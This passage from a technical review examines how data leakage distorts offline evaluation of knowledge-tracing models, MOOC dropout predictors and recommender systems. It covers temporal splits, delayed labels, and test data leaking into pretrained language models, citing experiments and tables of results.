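All-in-one evaluation removes the leak from the test, but the model may still have trained on expanded rows. Copying the previous mark often works in training, so the model can learn to do that and learn less from the student's earlier answers. In live use, the answer is not yet known, so the model has no mark to copy. A leak in the training data can therefore lower live performance, in addition to the inflated scores that a leak in the test data can cause.

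Badran and Preisach tested this in *KTbench* (2024) and again in their 2025 paper, which is the source of these figures. They replaced every concept in ASSISTments2009 with two identical copies under different names. This raised the number of concepts per question from 1.20 to 2.39 without changing the students, questions or answers. They held out 20% of the students for an all-in-one test and trained on the rest. DKT's AUC fell from .699 to .631, and AKT's from .733 to .636.

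They then trained versions of both models that used a neutral "mask" label to hide the marks that could leak. The table compares these with the original models on five datasets. Riiid2020 comes from a commercial tutoring app. The Duolingo data come from the 2018 competition and cover English speakers learning Spanish, with words as the concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts per question | DKT | DKT with mask | AKT | AKT with mask |
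|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments2009 | 1.20 | .699 | .719 | .733 | .754 |
| ASSISTments2009, concepts duplicated | 2.39 | .631 | .716 | .636 | .755 |
| Algebra2005 | 1.35 | .807 | .818 | .759 | .828 |
| Riiid2020 | 2.29 | .596 | .657 | .614 | .741 |
| Duolingo2018 | 2.70 | .652 | .868 | .702 | .881 |

With the mask, duplicating the concepts made almost no difference. The largest gains were on the datasets with the most concepts per question, as the explanation predicts. The Duolingo scores can't be compared with the competition's because Badran and Preisach scored whole questions instead of single words and tested on learners who were not in the training data.

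The gains in the table probably overstate the harm from leaked training labels. The mask also gives the model legitimate, useful information that the original DKT lacks, which is which concepts belong to the same question. Tuning matters as well. Liu and colleagues trained AKT on expanded rows with no mask but searched more than 200 settings, and its AUC for whole questions on Algebra2005 was .831. The masked version scored .828 and the unmasked one .759. The two groups used different test students and history lengths, so this comparison is loose too. The experiment with duplicated concepts is better evidence, because within each model only the concepts changed.

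Padi and colleagues found a similar loss with an ordinary input. To describe how hard a skill was, they gave each training row the average mark on all other answers for that skill, leaving out the row's own mark. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. The average of the other 99 is 59/99, or .596, for a right answer and 60/99, or .606, for a wrong one. Decision trees can learn to separate these two values and so recover each row's mark perfectly. Test rows have no such pattern, and AUC on them fell from about .77 to about .63. To fix this, Padi and colleagues divided the training rows into five groups and computed each row's average from the other four groups.

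### Hiding the marks that could leak

The mask changes the labels in the input rows. If a question has three concepts and the student gets it wrong, the first two rows carry the mask label and only the third carries "wrong". Because the true mark appears only in the last row, the model can't use it to predict any of that question's rows, but it can use it for the next question. The model's output is still the probability of a right answer, and the same masking applies in training and in testing. An evaluator can then run through the rows once and average the predictions for each question, which takes much less computation than all-in-one evaluation.

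Another remedy, for models based on attention, is to change the matrix that determines which rows the model may combine, with different weights, to compute each prediction. AKT's matrix already blocks the current row and all later ones. The corrected matrix also blocks earlier rows of the same question, so row *i* can use the mark in row *j* only if *j* comes before *i* and belongs to a different question. This raised AKT's AUC on the duplicated data from .636 to .737. On the original ASSISTments2009 data, the corrected model's AUC was .719, lower than unmodified AKT's .733, though that .719 figure varied considerably between training runs.

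Another option is to avoid expanding the questions. The network represents each pair of concept and mark as a list of numbers, and averaging these lists over a question's concepts gives one input per question. With this change, DKT scored .707 on both versions of ASSISTments2009. Badran and Preisach later tried averaging with AKT in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025). Averaging did nearly as well as the mask on three datasets, but on the Duolingo data it scored only .768, against .881 with the mask. Averaging makes it hard to keep information about individual concepts, such as how long ago the student last practised each one.

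For recurrent networks, the software can replace each mark that might leak with the model's own prediction of it. DKT trained this way scored within .002 of the masked version on every dataset. Errors in early predictions could affect later ones, but they have little chance to accumulate because each question has only a few concepts.

Other researchers treat each combination of concepts as a new concept. A question on "subtraction and addition" then has one row, so the model has no earlier row from which to copy the answer. This suits datasets with few combinations. ASSISTments2009 has 149, but Riiid2020 has 1,519 combinations of only 188 concepts, so many combinations have few answers to learn from. A new question may also have a combination that never occurred in training. Padi and colleagues instead kept only the most common concept of each question, which is simple but discards the others.

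### Choosing between models on a leaking score

Even if the final test is sound, a leak in the validation data can lead the evaluator to choose the wrong model. Suppose model A has an AUC of .70 on first rows and copies every mark on second rows, while model B has an AUC of .74 on both and never copies. With two concepts per question, one-by-one validation gives A an AUC of .925 and B an AUC of .74, so the evaluator keeps A. The final all-in-one test then correctly estimates A's AUC as .70, but the evaluator has already discarded B, which would have scored .74.

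The same thing can happen within a single training run. Developers usually validate a model after every pass through the data and keep the version with the best score. If the model gets better at copying as training continues, they may keep a late version that has become worse at predicting from the student's history.

According to Badran and Preisach, every implementation they know of validates one-by-one, because all-in-one evaluation needs a separate calculation for each concept and is too slow to repeat throughout training. They selected their unmasked DKT and AKT models this way too. DKT's validation scores were far higher on the duplicated data than on the original data, while its test score was much lower. Its test AUC of .631 may therefore reflect poor selection as well as poor training, and the experiment does not separate the two. An evaluator who can't use a mask could run all-in-one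 validation on a small random sample of students. The smaller sample would make the scores noisier, but they would still be more useful for selecting a model than precise scores that are misleading.

Models also need equally long histories for a fair comparison. A limit of 150 rows covers fewer than 150 questions when the software expands questions into multiple rows. In the Duolingo data, 150 questions can fill about 400 rows. When Badran and Preisach changed only DKT's limit, from 150 questions to 150 rows, its AUC rose from .652 to .662 on the Duolingo data and from .807 to .815 on Algebra2005.

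### Labels that exist only when a course is over

Some labels take months to arrive. Most students in massive open online courses (MOOCs) drop out, and staff would like to contact those at risk before they leave. But staff can't be certain who has dropped out until the course ends. *Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction* (Whitehill, Mohan and colleagues, 2017) lists 17 earlier studies, 14 of which trained and tested models on students from the same course. Staff can't train such a model while the course is running, because the training labels don't exist yet.

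To measure how much this matters, they used 40 courses from HarvardX, Harvard's online programme, with about 528,000 participants in total. The label was whether a student earned enough points for a certificate. Each week, a logistic regression predicted this label from 73 inputs, including the student's age group, the number of videos watched and the days since the last visit. The activity inputs covered only the days up to the prediction.

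Whitehill and colleagues trained this model on four kinds of labels. They averaged the AUCs over the eight weeks up to the first date on which anyone could have enough points for a certificate. They stopped there because some students would then have already qualified, and identifying them would only recover a known result.

| Training labels | Could staff have had them during the course? | AUC |
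|---|---|---|
| Certificates in the same course | No | .902 |
| Activity in the previous week of the same course | Yes, after two weeks | .873 |
| Certificates in the 39 other courses | Only from courses that had ended | .856 |
| Certificates in one other course in the same field | Yes, if that course had ended | .769 |

The second method trains the model on a proxy label, a substitute outcome that is known earlier. At the start of week 5, for example, staff know which students were active in week 4. They can train a model to predict that activity from the earlier weeks, then apply it to all the data so far to predict who will earn a certificate. Although being active in one week differs from finishing a course, the AUC was only .029 lower than with the true labels, which would not have been available yet.

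Training on 39 other courses lowered the AUC by .046, to .856, and training on one other course lowered it by about .13. Even the .856 is partly unrealistic, because some of the 39 courses ran later than the course being predicted. A model for a course in early 2014, for example, was trained on certificates from 2015 and 2016. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the delay, because each also changes the course or the meaning of the label. They do show what staff could expect from the alternatives. A poor choice can be worse than no training at all, since ranking students only by the number of days since their last visit gave an AUC of .82, well above the model trained on one other course.

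If the same course ran again with the same content and the same kind of students, the first run's labels would be available, so .902 would be a fair estimate for the second run. Whitehill and colleagues think such a repeat is unlikely in practice.

The same rule applies to any label with a waiting period. Suppose a shop predicts whether customers will return a purchase within 30 days, and retrains the model on 1 June. Only purchases made by 2 May have had the full 30 days. Of 100 coats sold on 20 May, customers may have returned six by 1 June. If the analyst trains on every purchase whose outcome is known, the training data will include the six returned coats but not the other 94, so the model will overestimate how often customers return purchases. The analyst should leave out all purchases made after 2 May, including the six returned coats.

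### Tests that hide too much

The organisers of the Duolingo competition made the opposite mistake by hiding marks that a live app would have had almost at once. Osika and colleagues plotted how their prediction error grew with distance from the last known mark. They measured it by log loss, which penalises a prediction more the less probability it gave to the true outcome. Each point on their curve for the English track is the average loss from the start of the test period up to that moment, so the loss on the last exercises must be higher than the curve's final value.

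Osika and colleagues suggested three causes. Learners and exercises change over time, so older data become less relevant. The model also has less recent information about each learner. Finally, the model may be overconfident because it always had recent marks for every learner during training. The first cause would affect a live app that doesn't retrain, but the other two come mainly from hiding the marks. They did not measure the three separately, so the curve doesn't show how much error a live app would avoid.

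A model that has to predict without recent marks should also be trained without them. Osika and colleagues trained their recurrent network this way. They took stretches of up to 256 interactions from a learner's history, replaced the marks in the second half with "unknown", and trained the network only on its predictions for that half. Because the network processes one word at a time, it learned to predict up to 128 words ahead. The average learner in the English track had about 150 words in the test.

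Rich and colleagues needed another method because their decision trees used summaries such as a learner's running error rate on each word. In the training data, these summaries included the mark from the previous exercise. In a test with *n* exercises, the exercise to predict follows between 0 and *n* − 1 exercises without marks. So for each training row they drew a random whole number *r* from 0 to *n* − 1 and ignored the marks of the *r* exercises just before it. If a learner had 50 test exercises and the draw for exercise 200 was 12, the error rates used marks only up to exercise 187. The model still received a count of the times the learner had met the word in exercises without known marks.

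This makes the training rows resemble the test rows, but we don't know how much it helped, because Rich and colleagues did not report a version trained with all the marks. They finished within .01 AUC of the winners in every track. Removing all their inputs about a learner's past encounters with a word hurt performance less than they had expected, which suggests that the benefit was modest.

Hiding marks is realistic when the live system must predict several answers at once. For example, a teacher setting homework needs predictions for the whole sheet before the student starts. Liu and colleagues tested this case by giving models the first 20% to 90% of each student's answers and having them predict the rest, and found that accuracy improved as the known share grew. They also compared predicting all the remaining answers directly with feeding each predicted answer back in as if it were real.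 Feeding predictions back mostly did worse on a set of programming exercises, where the models were weak and their errors accumulated. It did much better than direct prediction on Bridge2006, which has the longest histories.

Rich and colleagues' method would need a different distribution for *r* in a service that marks answers immediately. Suppose 95% of marks arrive before the next exercise, and the rest come from tablets that have been offline for up to 20 exercises. Then the developer should set *r* to 0 for 95% of the training rows and draw it from the delays in the service's records for the others. The test should delay marks in the same way. Delivering every mark at once would overstate performance for students with offline tablets, while hiding marks for everyone would understate it for the rest.

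## How later events of other users enter training

A leave-one-out split lets the model train on other users' later events even when the inputs and labels are sound, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben. This matters because most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from the behaviour of other users with overlapping histories.

### A chain of three users

Ji and colleagues explain the mechanism with three users. A and B have rated some of the same items, and so have B and C. The model trains on all three histories together, regardless of when the events happened. It learns that A resembles B and that B resembles C, so it treats A and C as similar. It may then recommend C's items to A, although all of them came out after A's last event in the log.

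A and C have no items in common, so the model can connect them only through B. Suppose A's training history has ten items. B rated the same ten and later ten newer ones, and C rated those newer ten plus twenty more. Some models work roughly by following links between users and items. A random walk from A goes to one of A's items, then to B, who also rated it, then to one of B's twenty items, then to the other user who rated that item, and finally to one of that user's items. Half of these walks lead back to A's old items, and the other half go through C to an item that came out after A's last event. If the training data stopped at A's last event, B would have only the ten old items, C would be absent, and every walk would end on an old item.

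This leak can raise or lower the score. A future item in A's list can never be a hit, and it takes the place of an item that A could have chosen, so it tends to lower the score. But later events also contain information about items that already existed at the time. If many people with A's tastes bought a certain film a year later, the model learns to associate that film with A's history, which raises the score when the film is A's hidden target.

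### Random splits

Random splits have the same problem. The table compares four ways of dividing a log.

| Split | Test events | Can training include the same user's later events? | Can training include other users' later events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random by event | A random share of all events | Yes | Yes |
| Random by user | All events of randomly chosen users | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | Each user's last event | No | Yes |
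| Global temporal | All events after one date | No | No |

A random split by event does the least to keep later events out of training. If Ana rated a film in March and its sequel in June, the model may train on the June rating and then be tested on the March one.

A random split by user is user-disjoint, but it doesn't separate time periods. It keeps Ana's events out of training but leaves Ben's later purchases in. The evaluator also has to give the model some of Ana's events as input, and if the evaluator ignores dates when choosing them, they may come from after the target.

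### Adding later years to the training data

To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues kept the test events fixed and varied how much later data the models trained on. They took ten years of data from each of four sources: MovieLens-25M (9.8 million film ratings), Yelp (3.1 million reviews of local businesses), and Amazon reviews of music (115,000) and electronics (1.75 million). The test set was the last event of every user whose history ended in year five. In the first run, the models trained on all other events up to the end of that year. Each later run added a year, until the training data covered all ten. They then repeated the experiment with test events from year seven.

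Ji and colleagues used four models. BPR represents users and items as lists of numbers and learns to rank the items a user chose above the others. NeuMF adds a neural network to this approach, and LightGCN spreads information along the links between users and items, much like the walks above. SASRec, described earlier, is the only one that reads a user's events in order. For each run, the researchers retuned the models and had them rank the whole catalogue.

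The first run still contained some leakage, because the training data for a test event in January of year five included events up to December of that year. Yet Ji and colleagues report no future items in this run for any model or dataset, which suggests that they counted only items from after the test year.

When trained on all ten years of data, every model recommended items that were not yet available at the time of the test event. The table shows these items as a share of all top-20 recommendations for the year-five test events, calculated from the published counts.

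| Dataset | Test events | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M | 3,171 | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 1.6% |
| Yelp | 3,093 | 3.0% | 8.4% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Amazon music | 829 | 7.2% | 9.5% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| Amazon electronics | 652 | 1.5% | 20.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The share did not rise steadily with the amount of later data. SASRec's share on electronics was 4.8% with two extra years and 0.1% with five. For test events from year seven, only three later years of data were available, and no model's share exceeded 3.1% on any dataset.

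The MovieLens figures may be low because many users enter all their ratings in a single day, so few of them can act as B, connecting one year's films with another's. The counts are also approximate because Ji and colleagues took an item's first rating in their data as its release date. They dropped users who were already active when the ten years began, so an old film that only those users had rated could look new. Products with known launch dates avoid this ambiguity. *Impact of Temporal Context on Recommender Systems Along Global Timeline* (Ji, 2024) compares the activity of successive iPad models in the electronics data with their release dates.

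Besides introducing future items, later data can change recommendation lists as a whole. In a separate experiment with LightGCN and SASRec, Ji and colleagues kept the settings fixed and compared whole lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of twenty with ten items in common have a similarity of 10/30, or .33. Because training involves some randomness, they trained each version seven times to see how much the lists varied when the data stayed the same. Later data changed the lists more than this randomness did, and the change tended to grow with each added year.

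### Higher scores, lower scores and a different order

The next table shows how later data changed the hit rate, the share of test events whose target appeared in the top 20. Ji and colleagues added one to five later years of data, and each cell gives the lowest and highest change relative to the first run.

| Dataset | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M | −8.0% to +2.3% | −4.1% to +0.9% | −3.8% to +11.1% | −5.3% to +17.2% |
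| Yelp | −17.8% to +9.2% | −6.1% to +18.3% | −0.3% to +10.8% | −13.6% to +1.9% |
| Amazon music | +19.3% to +37.2% | +39.6% to +65.6% | 0% to +22.8% | −5.4% to +3.3% |
| Amazon electronics | +6.4% to +22.9% | −38.1% to +14.3% | −9.7% to +22.4% | −7.5% to +62.5% |

In 12 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, the hit rate rose with some amounts of later data and fell with others. In the other four, it never fell. Measured by NDCG@20, SASRec did worse on Yelp in every run with later data. An evaluator who knows that a test leaks therefore can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount, or even assume that the score is too high.

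Some of these changes may not come from leakage. Adding years also adds data, and on Amazon music the training set grew from about 18,000 events to 114,000. A model with too little data would probably improve with six times as much from any period, which may be why the rises on this dataset were so consistent. Chance also affects the results, even though the figures are averages of three training runs, because the electronics test set has only 652 events. A model that found the target for 2% of them would have 13 hits, and a rise of 62.5% would mean only eight more.

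Adding training data from the wrong period can also make predictions worse. Tastes and catalogues change, so a model trained on ten years of data learns average behaviour over the decade instead of behaviour in year five.

The order of the models changed as well. The table ranks them by hit rate, from best to worst.

| Dataset | No later years in training | Five later years in training |
|---|---|---|
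| MovieLens-25M | SASRec, BPR, NeuMF, LightGCN | SASRec, LightGCN, NeuMF, BPR |
| Yelp | LightGCN, SASRec, BPR, NeuMF | LightGCN, BPR, SASRec, NeuMF |
| Amazon music | LightGCN, BPR, SASRec, NeuMF | BPR, LightGCN, NeuMF, SASRec |
| Amazon electronics | LightGCN, BPR, NeuMF, SASRec | LightGCN, SASRec, BPR, NeuMF |

On three of the four datasets, the same model was best whether training included none of the later years or all of them. Ji and colleagues' conclusion that comparing models is meaningless when data leak therefore seems too strong for choosing the best model. The ranking below first place is much less reliable. On electronics, SASRec ranked last without the later years and second with all of them.

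### A popularity baseline without a date

Researchers often compare a new model with a popularity baseline, which recommends the same items to everyone, usually those that occur most often in the training data. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, argues that this definition of popularity makes little sense without a timeline. Real popularity rankings, such as the weekly *New York Times* best-seller list, cover a short period and change constantly, whereas a count over a ten-year log gives one fixed ranking for the whole decade.

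Suppose film P gets 100 ratings a month for ten years, or 12,000 in total. Film Q opens in May 2015, gets 900 ratings in its first month, and ends up with 3,000. Film R comes out in 2018 and gets 15,000. For a user who visits in June 2015, ranking films by the number of ratings they received in the past month would put Q first. The usual baseline ranks films by their total number of ratings, so it puts R first, P second and Q last, even though R won't come out for another three years.

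These counts include later events, as the shop's yearly sales totals did in the example of lamps and fans, but here the later events often make the baseline worse. Sun cites an experiment on MovieLens in which a realistic definition of popularity improved the baseline's performance by at least 70%. A baseline that is too weak makes every other model look better than it is. If the baseline scores .050 and a new model .080, the new model appears 60% better. A 70% improvement would bring the baseline to .085, ahead of the new model.

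According to Sun, researchers define popularity this way so that the comparison is fair, with every method learning from the same training set. But a live service could update a popularity list every hour with very little computation, so giving the baseline stale or future counts makes the comparison unfair. An evaluator can instead count events over, say, the week before each test event, and choose the length of that window on validation data.

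### Item pairs that occur in both training and test data

Later events can also make a test easier by showing the model which items people are about to view one after another. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) measured this in three logs of visits to online shops. They calculated the share of transitions in the test (a visitor viewing one item and then another) that also occurred in training.

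| Log | Period covered | Leave-one-out | Split at one date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailRocket | About 4½ months | 36% | 24% |
| Rees46 | 2 months | 53% | 42% |
| Coveo | 18 days | 37% | 38% |

Hidasi and Czapp gave both splits test sets of equal size, because the share of test transitions that also appear in training depends on how much data each part contains. On RetailRocket, a model that only remembered past transitions would have seen 1.5 times as many of the test transitions under leave-one-out as under the other split. Coveo shows no such difference, which Hidasi and Czapp attribute to its short period, when behaviour had little time to change. The length of a log is therefore a quick guide to how much this leak is likely to matter, though two months were enough for a clear difference on Rees46.

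These figures describe the data, not any model's accuracy, but they suggest that a method that mainly memorises pairs gains more from the overlap than one that generalises to new products. Leave-one-out may therefore favour methods that memorise.

According to the same paper, the held-out event may not be the user's last. The Amazon and Steam data record only the day of each event, and MovieLens users often enter several ratings at the same moment. In MovieLens10M, 27% of events share their timestamp with another event by the same user, as do 33% in Amazon's beauty data. If the evaluator takes one of several tied events as the target, some of the input may have come later.

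Tied timestamps can also create false patterns. The MovieLens10M file comes sorted by user and then by film number. If two people rate the same three films in different orders, but each person's ratings share a timestamp, the file lists the films in the same order for both. Hidasi and Czapp compared a sequential model, GRU4Rec, with a version that could not use the order of events. Removing the order cut the share of targets ranked in the top 20 by 25% on MovieLens10M, but by less than 4% on Amazon beauty and Yelp. They attribute the apparent value of order on MovieLens10M to the file's sorting. Shuffling tied events before training would be a simple way to check this.

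### Leave-one-out against a single cutoff

Ji and colleagues tested only one sequential model. Le, Liu, Glowacka and Medlar tested nine in *Flood Warning*. That study was still under review when Liu summarised it in the doctoral thesis *Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2025). They compared ordinary leave-one-out with a version that uses a single cutoff date for all users. In that version, the test target is each user's first event after the cutoff, and the models train only on events before it. Users with no event after the cutoff stay in the training data but are not tested.

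Scores fell on all four datasets when the single cutoff replaced leave-one-out. The cutoff's smaller training set could explain part of the fall, so the researchers also ran leave-one-out on a random sample of its training data, about as large as the cutoff's training set. The table gives the fall in NDCG@10 from leave-one-out to the single cutoff, with the whole catalogue ranked.

| Dataset | Compared with leave-one-out on all its training data | Compared with leave-one-out on a training set of similar size |
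|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | −90.0% | −88.9% |
| Amazon beauty | −78.3% | −69.8% |
| Yelp | −53.1% | −14.2% |
| Steam | −16.5% | −2.6% |

Liu concludes that, in most cases, the size of the training set falls far short of explaining the drop in scores. On this measure, that holds for MovieLens-1M and Amazon beauty but not for Yelp and Steam, where the smaller training set accounts for most of the drop. If leave-one-out scores 100 on Yelp, it would score about 55 with the smaller training set, and the single cutoff scores about 47. With recall@10, the share of targets in the top ten, the drops that remain after correcting for training set size are larger, at 25% on Yelp and 13% on Steam.

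The two tests also score different people on different events, so the remaining difference isn't purely leakage either. Leave-one-out includes every user, whereas the single cutoff includes only those who came back after that date. Even under leave-one-out, predictions for these returning users scored considerably lower than predictions for the rest. Liu takes this as further evidence of leakage, because the other users left earlier and more of the training data therefore comes from after their test events. But returning users may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Sun describes research in which people who had used a service for longer, or more often, received less accurate recommendations.

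The 90% fall on MovieLens-1M is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Ji and colleagues, in which five extra years of data never changed SASRec's hit rate on MovieLens-25M by more than 17.2%. Their design better isolates the effect of the training data because the test events stay the same. But even their first run included events from the weeks after each test event, and these may be the most informative. The true effect of leakage could therefore be larger than their figures and smaller than those in *Flood Warning*. To narrow this down, an evaluator could score the same returning users on the same targets twice, once with a model trained only on events before the cutoff and once with a model also trained on other users' later events. Random sampling could keep the two training sets the same size.

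*Flood Warning* also found that the models' ranking changed greatly. On Steam, the sequential model that ranked last under leave-one-out ranked first with the single cutoff. On most of the datasets, at least one general recommender, which ignores the order of events, beat all nine sequential models once the later data were removed. A team that relied on leave-one-out might have chosen a more complicated model that gave worse recommendations.

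### Test events inside a pretrained language model

A cutoff date controls only the data that the evaluator uses for training. Some recommenders now start from a language model that another organisation has trained on text that may include public datasets such as MovieLens. The weights can then contain the test events before the evaluator splits the data.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, simulated this leakage by giving Vicuna-7B, an open language model, extra training on recommendation data written out as text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then built the same recommenders on the original and altered models and compared the results.

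In one experiment, the leaked text was a random 10% of MovieLens-1M, including some of the test data. In another, the leaked text came from six other datasets covering music, news, places and several kinds of products. The table gives the AUC on MovieLens-1M for three recommenders. TALLRec uses only the language model, and the other two also use collaborative filtering.

| Recommender | Original model | After leaking MovieLens data | After leaking the other six datasets |
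|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | .704 | .880 | .523 |
| CoLLM-MF | .723 | .823 | .635 |
| BinLLM | .738 | .846 | .623 |

Leaked data from the same domain raised the scores, and data from other domains lowered them. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the two, the result depended on the recommender and the dataset. Scores rose for six of the 14 combinations and fell for the other eight, with changes between −12.5% and +7.0%.

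To test whether the gains came from memory, they separated the user-item pairs in the test set that had appeared in the leaked text from those that had not. BinLLM's AUC on MovieLens-1M rose by 29.3% on the pairs it had seen but by only 2.6% on the others. On Amazon book data, the rises were 11.1% and 1.0%. Most of the gain would therefore disappear in a live service, where every event is new.

The other six datasets contain none of the test events, so the losses come from unsuitable training rather than test leakage in the usual sense. The format of the text seems to matter. Data from Epinions, a product review site, had the same format as the MovieLens data and made little difference, whereas music tags and product attributes lowered the scores considerably.

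The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because some of the figures are inconsistent. If about 10% of the test pairs had leaked, an AUC of .959 on those pairs and .756 on the rest could give at most about .80 overall, but the table lists .846 for BinLLM. Different random samples are unlikely to explain so large a gap. BinLLM also has an AUC of exactly .7823 for two different mixtures of leaked data, although Zhang and colleagues describe the samples as independent.

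It is also unclear how well the simulation represents ordinary pretraining. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate conservative because LoRA has less capacity to memorise than full training. But they trained the model only on recommendation data, while in ordinary pretraining the same rows would be a tiny part of the text. They also cite earlier evidence that language models can memorise recommendation datasets, but they did not check whether the original model, Vicuna-7B, had already memorised MovieLens-1M. If it had, the comparison misses that part of the leak.

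With a larger model, the effects of the mixed leak were smaller, but their direction was still hard to predict. The leak changed BinLLM's AUC by −1.4% on MovieLens-1M and +1.5% on the book data with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compared with +6.0% and −9.1% with Vicuna-7B.

### What a pretraining date can rule out

Developers often publish a pretraining cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data. If that date is accurate and covers all of the model's training, a test that uses only later events excludes memorised outcomes. Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, which they have not tested, that uses only events from after the model's release. The difference matters because developers usually keep training a model after pretraining, sometimes on newer data. A hosted model may also change without a new name, so the evaluator should record the exact version.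 If the model can search the web during the test, it may find the outcomes there, whichever date the evaluator uses.

An event that happened before a model's training cutoff was not necessarily in its training data. For example, a shop's private log from 2019 may never have been on the internet, in which case a model from 2025 could not have memorised its rows.

Such a model can still contain information that no system had in 2019. Its training data may show which products became best-sellers in 2020, or which unknown author later won a prize. This is future-information leakage even though the test data stayed private. Under the availability rule, the weights also have an availability time, which is years after these test events. A test meant to estimate next month's performance therefore lets the model use hindsight about 2019 products that it won't have about new ones.

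A correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user has watched the first two *Star Wars* films, and the altered model correctly names the third as the target. They treat this as recall of the leaked data, but anyone who knows the series could make the same guess. A more useful check is to remove the titles and dates that make such guesses possible, or to ask the model to continue rows that it could have learned only from a copy of the dataset file, such as a particular user's ratings in their stored order. Success would show that the model has memorised at least part of the file, but failure would not show that it was never trained on the data, because a model can benefit from data that it cannot recite.

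## Choosing the cutoff date, the targets and the validation data

A global temporal split keeps other users' later events out of training. Two evaluators can still run very different tests with the same cutoff date, because each also chooses which later events to use as prediction targets, what data the model receives before each prediction, and which earlier events to reserve for validation.

### Splitting a log at one date

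Suppose a music service has a log that runs from 1 January to 31 October. The evaluator sets the cutoff at the start of 1 October and trains the model only on earlier events.

The model's input keeps growing after training, as it does in live use. To predict a track that a listener plays on 20 October, the model uses everything the listener played earlier, including tracks from 5 October, except plays that the live system would not yet have received.

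Some people have events on only one side of the cutoff. A listener who left in August contributes to training but not to the test. A listener who joined on 10 October can still be in the test, but the model needs an earlier event to predict from, so Gusak and colleagues use such a person's first event only as input and start predicting at the second.

### Five ways to choose the targets

Suppose a listener called Mia played tracks A, B and C before the cutoff, then D on 5 October, E three minutes later and F on 20 October. The model ranks D 30th given A to C, E first given A to D, and F seventh given A to E. These predictions have NDCG@10 scores of 0, 1 and .33, so the model's test score for Mia depends on which of them the evaluator counts.

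| Target | What the model reads | What it must predict | Mia's NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | D | 0 |
| Last | A, B, C, D, E | F | .33 |
| Random | Everything before the chosen event | D, E or F, chosen by chance | 0, 1 or .33 |
| Successive | Everything before each event | D, then E, then F | .44, the average |
| All items | A, B, C | D, E and F together, in any order | .15 |

The all-items score needs an extended formula because one list now has several correct answers. NDCG@10 adds up 1/log₂(*r* + 1) for every correct item in the top ten and divides by the highest possible total, which is 2.13 for three items. The score is .15 if the model ranks E eighth and leaves D and F out of the top ten, which gives .32/2.13. This target suits a service that sends one list of suggestions for the whole month, but not one that makes a new recommendation after every track.

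Gusak and colleagues consider the successive target closest to live use, because a live system also predicts each event from everything before it. They average the scores within each user and then across users, which keeps very active users from dominating the result. If one user has 100 targets with an average score of .1 and another has a single target with a score of .5, the average over users is .30 but the average over targets is .10.

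*Where Do We Go From Here?* (Schnabel, 2022) recommended leave-one-out, which holds out one event per user, because users with more held-out items can count for more in the score. In its simulation, NDCG@10 rose about fourfold when the number of held-out items went from one to 20, although the recommendations were equally good. The successive target also avoids this effect because it scores one event at a time, and it keeps the cutoff date.

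Predicting every held-out event takes more computation than predicting a single last or random target per user. With 90% of events before the cutoff, the larger MovieLens dataset has about 18,600 test users with 108 held-out events each, which requires roughly two million predictions instead of one per user. If the targets are random, the evaluator should save the chosen events or average over several draws so that others can reproduce the score.

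### How well the alternatives agree

Gusak and colleagues tested how often these choices lead to the same conclusions about models. They used eight public datasets and treated every rating, review, click or play as an event. They repeatedly removed users and items with fewer than five events, and they dropped immediate repeats of the same item. The last two columns of the table describe the test period when 90% of events fall before the cutoff.

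| Dataset | Content | Events | Users | Days in log | Days in test | Users in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Amazon reviews | 199,000 | 22,363 | 4,424 | 71 | 27% |
| Sports | Amazon reviews | 296,000 | 35,598 | 4,521 | 88 | 29% |
| BeerAdvocate | Beer reviews | 1.5 million | 14,635 | 5,620 | 183 | 35% |
| MovieLens-1M | Film ratings | 1.0 million | 6,040 | 1,038 | 790 | 20% |
| MovieLens-20M | Film ratings | 20.0 million | 138,493 | 7,385 | 1,100 | 13% |
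| Diginetica | Online shop visits | 486,000 | 61,279 | 152 | 9 | 10% |
| YooChoose | Online shop visits | 2.8 million | 335,203 | 181 | 17 | 10% |
| Zvuk | Music streaming | 8.1 million | 19,267 | 91 | 8 | 44% |

They trained 320 configurations of three sequential models: 108 of a version of SASRec, 108 of BERT4Rec, which learns by filling in hidden items, and 104 of the recurrent network GRU4Rec. The configurations differed in settings such as network size and number of layers. Each test then ranked the configurations, scoring each one against the whole catalogue.

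Gusak and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of configuration pairs that two tests order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the correlation with the successive target for NDCG@10, averaged over the datasets. The last column is calculated from the correlation, assuming there are no ties.

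| Test | Mean Kendall correlation | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|
| Random event after the cutoff | .91 | 4.5% |
| Last event after the cutoff | .83 | 8.5% |
| Leave-one-out | .71 | 14.5% |
| First event after the cutoff | .62 | 19% |
| All events after the cutoff | .43 | 28.5% |

A cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee a better test. Replacing leave-one-out with a cutoff and the all-items target removes the leak but produces a ranking that agrees less with successive predictions. Some datasets also differ from the averages. The last-event target did no better than leave-one-out on MovieLens-1M and noticeably worse on MovieLens-20M, while the random-event target beat leave-one-out on both.

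These correlations measure agreement with another offline test, and the study did not compare either test with a live service. The comparison also favours the targets after the cutoff, because an evaluator can score one trained model on all of them, while leave-one-out needs a model trained on different data. Random variation between training runs would lower the correlation for leave-one-out even if the two tests measured the same thing.

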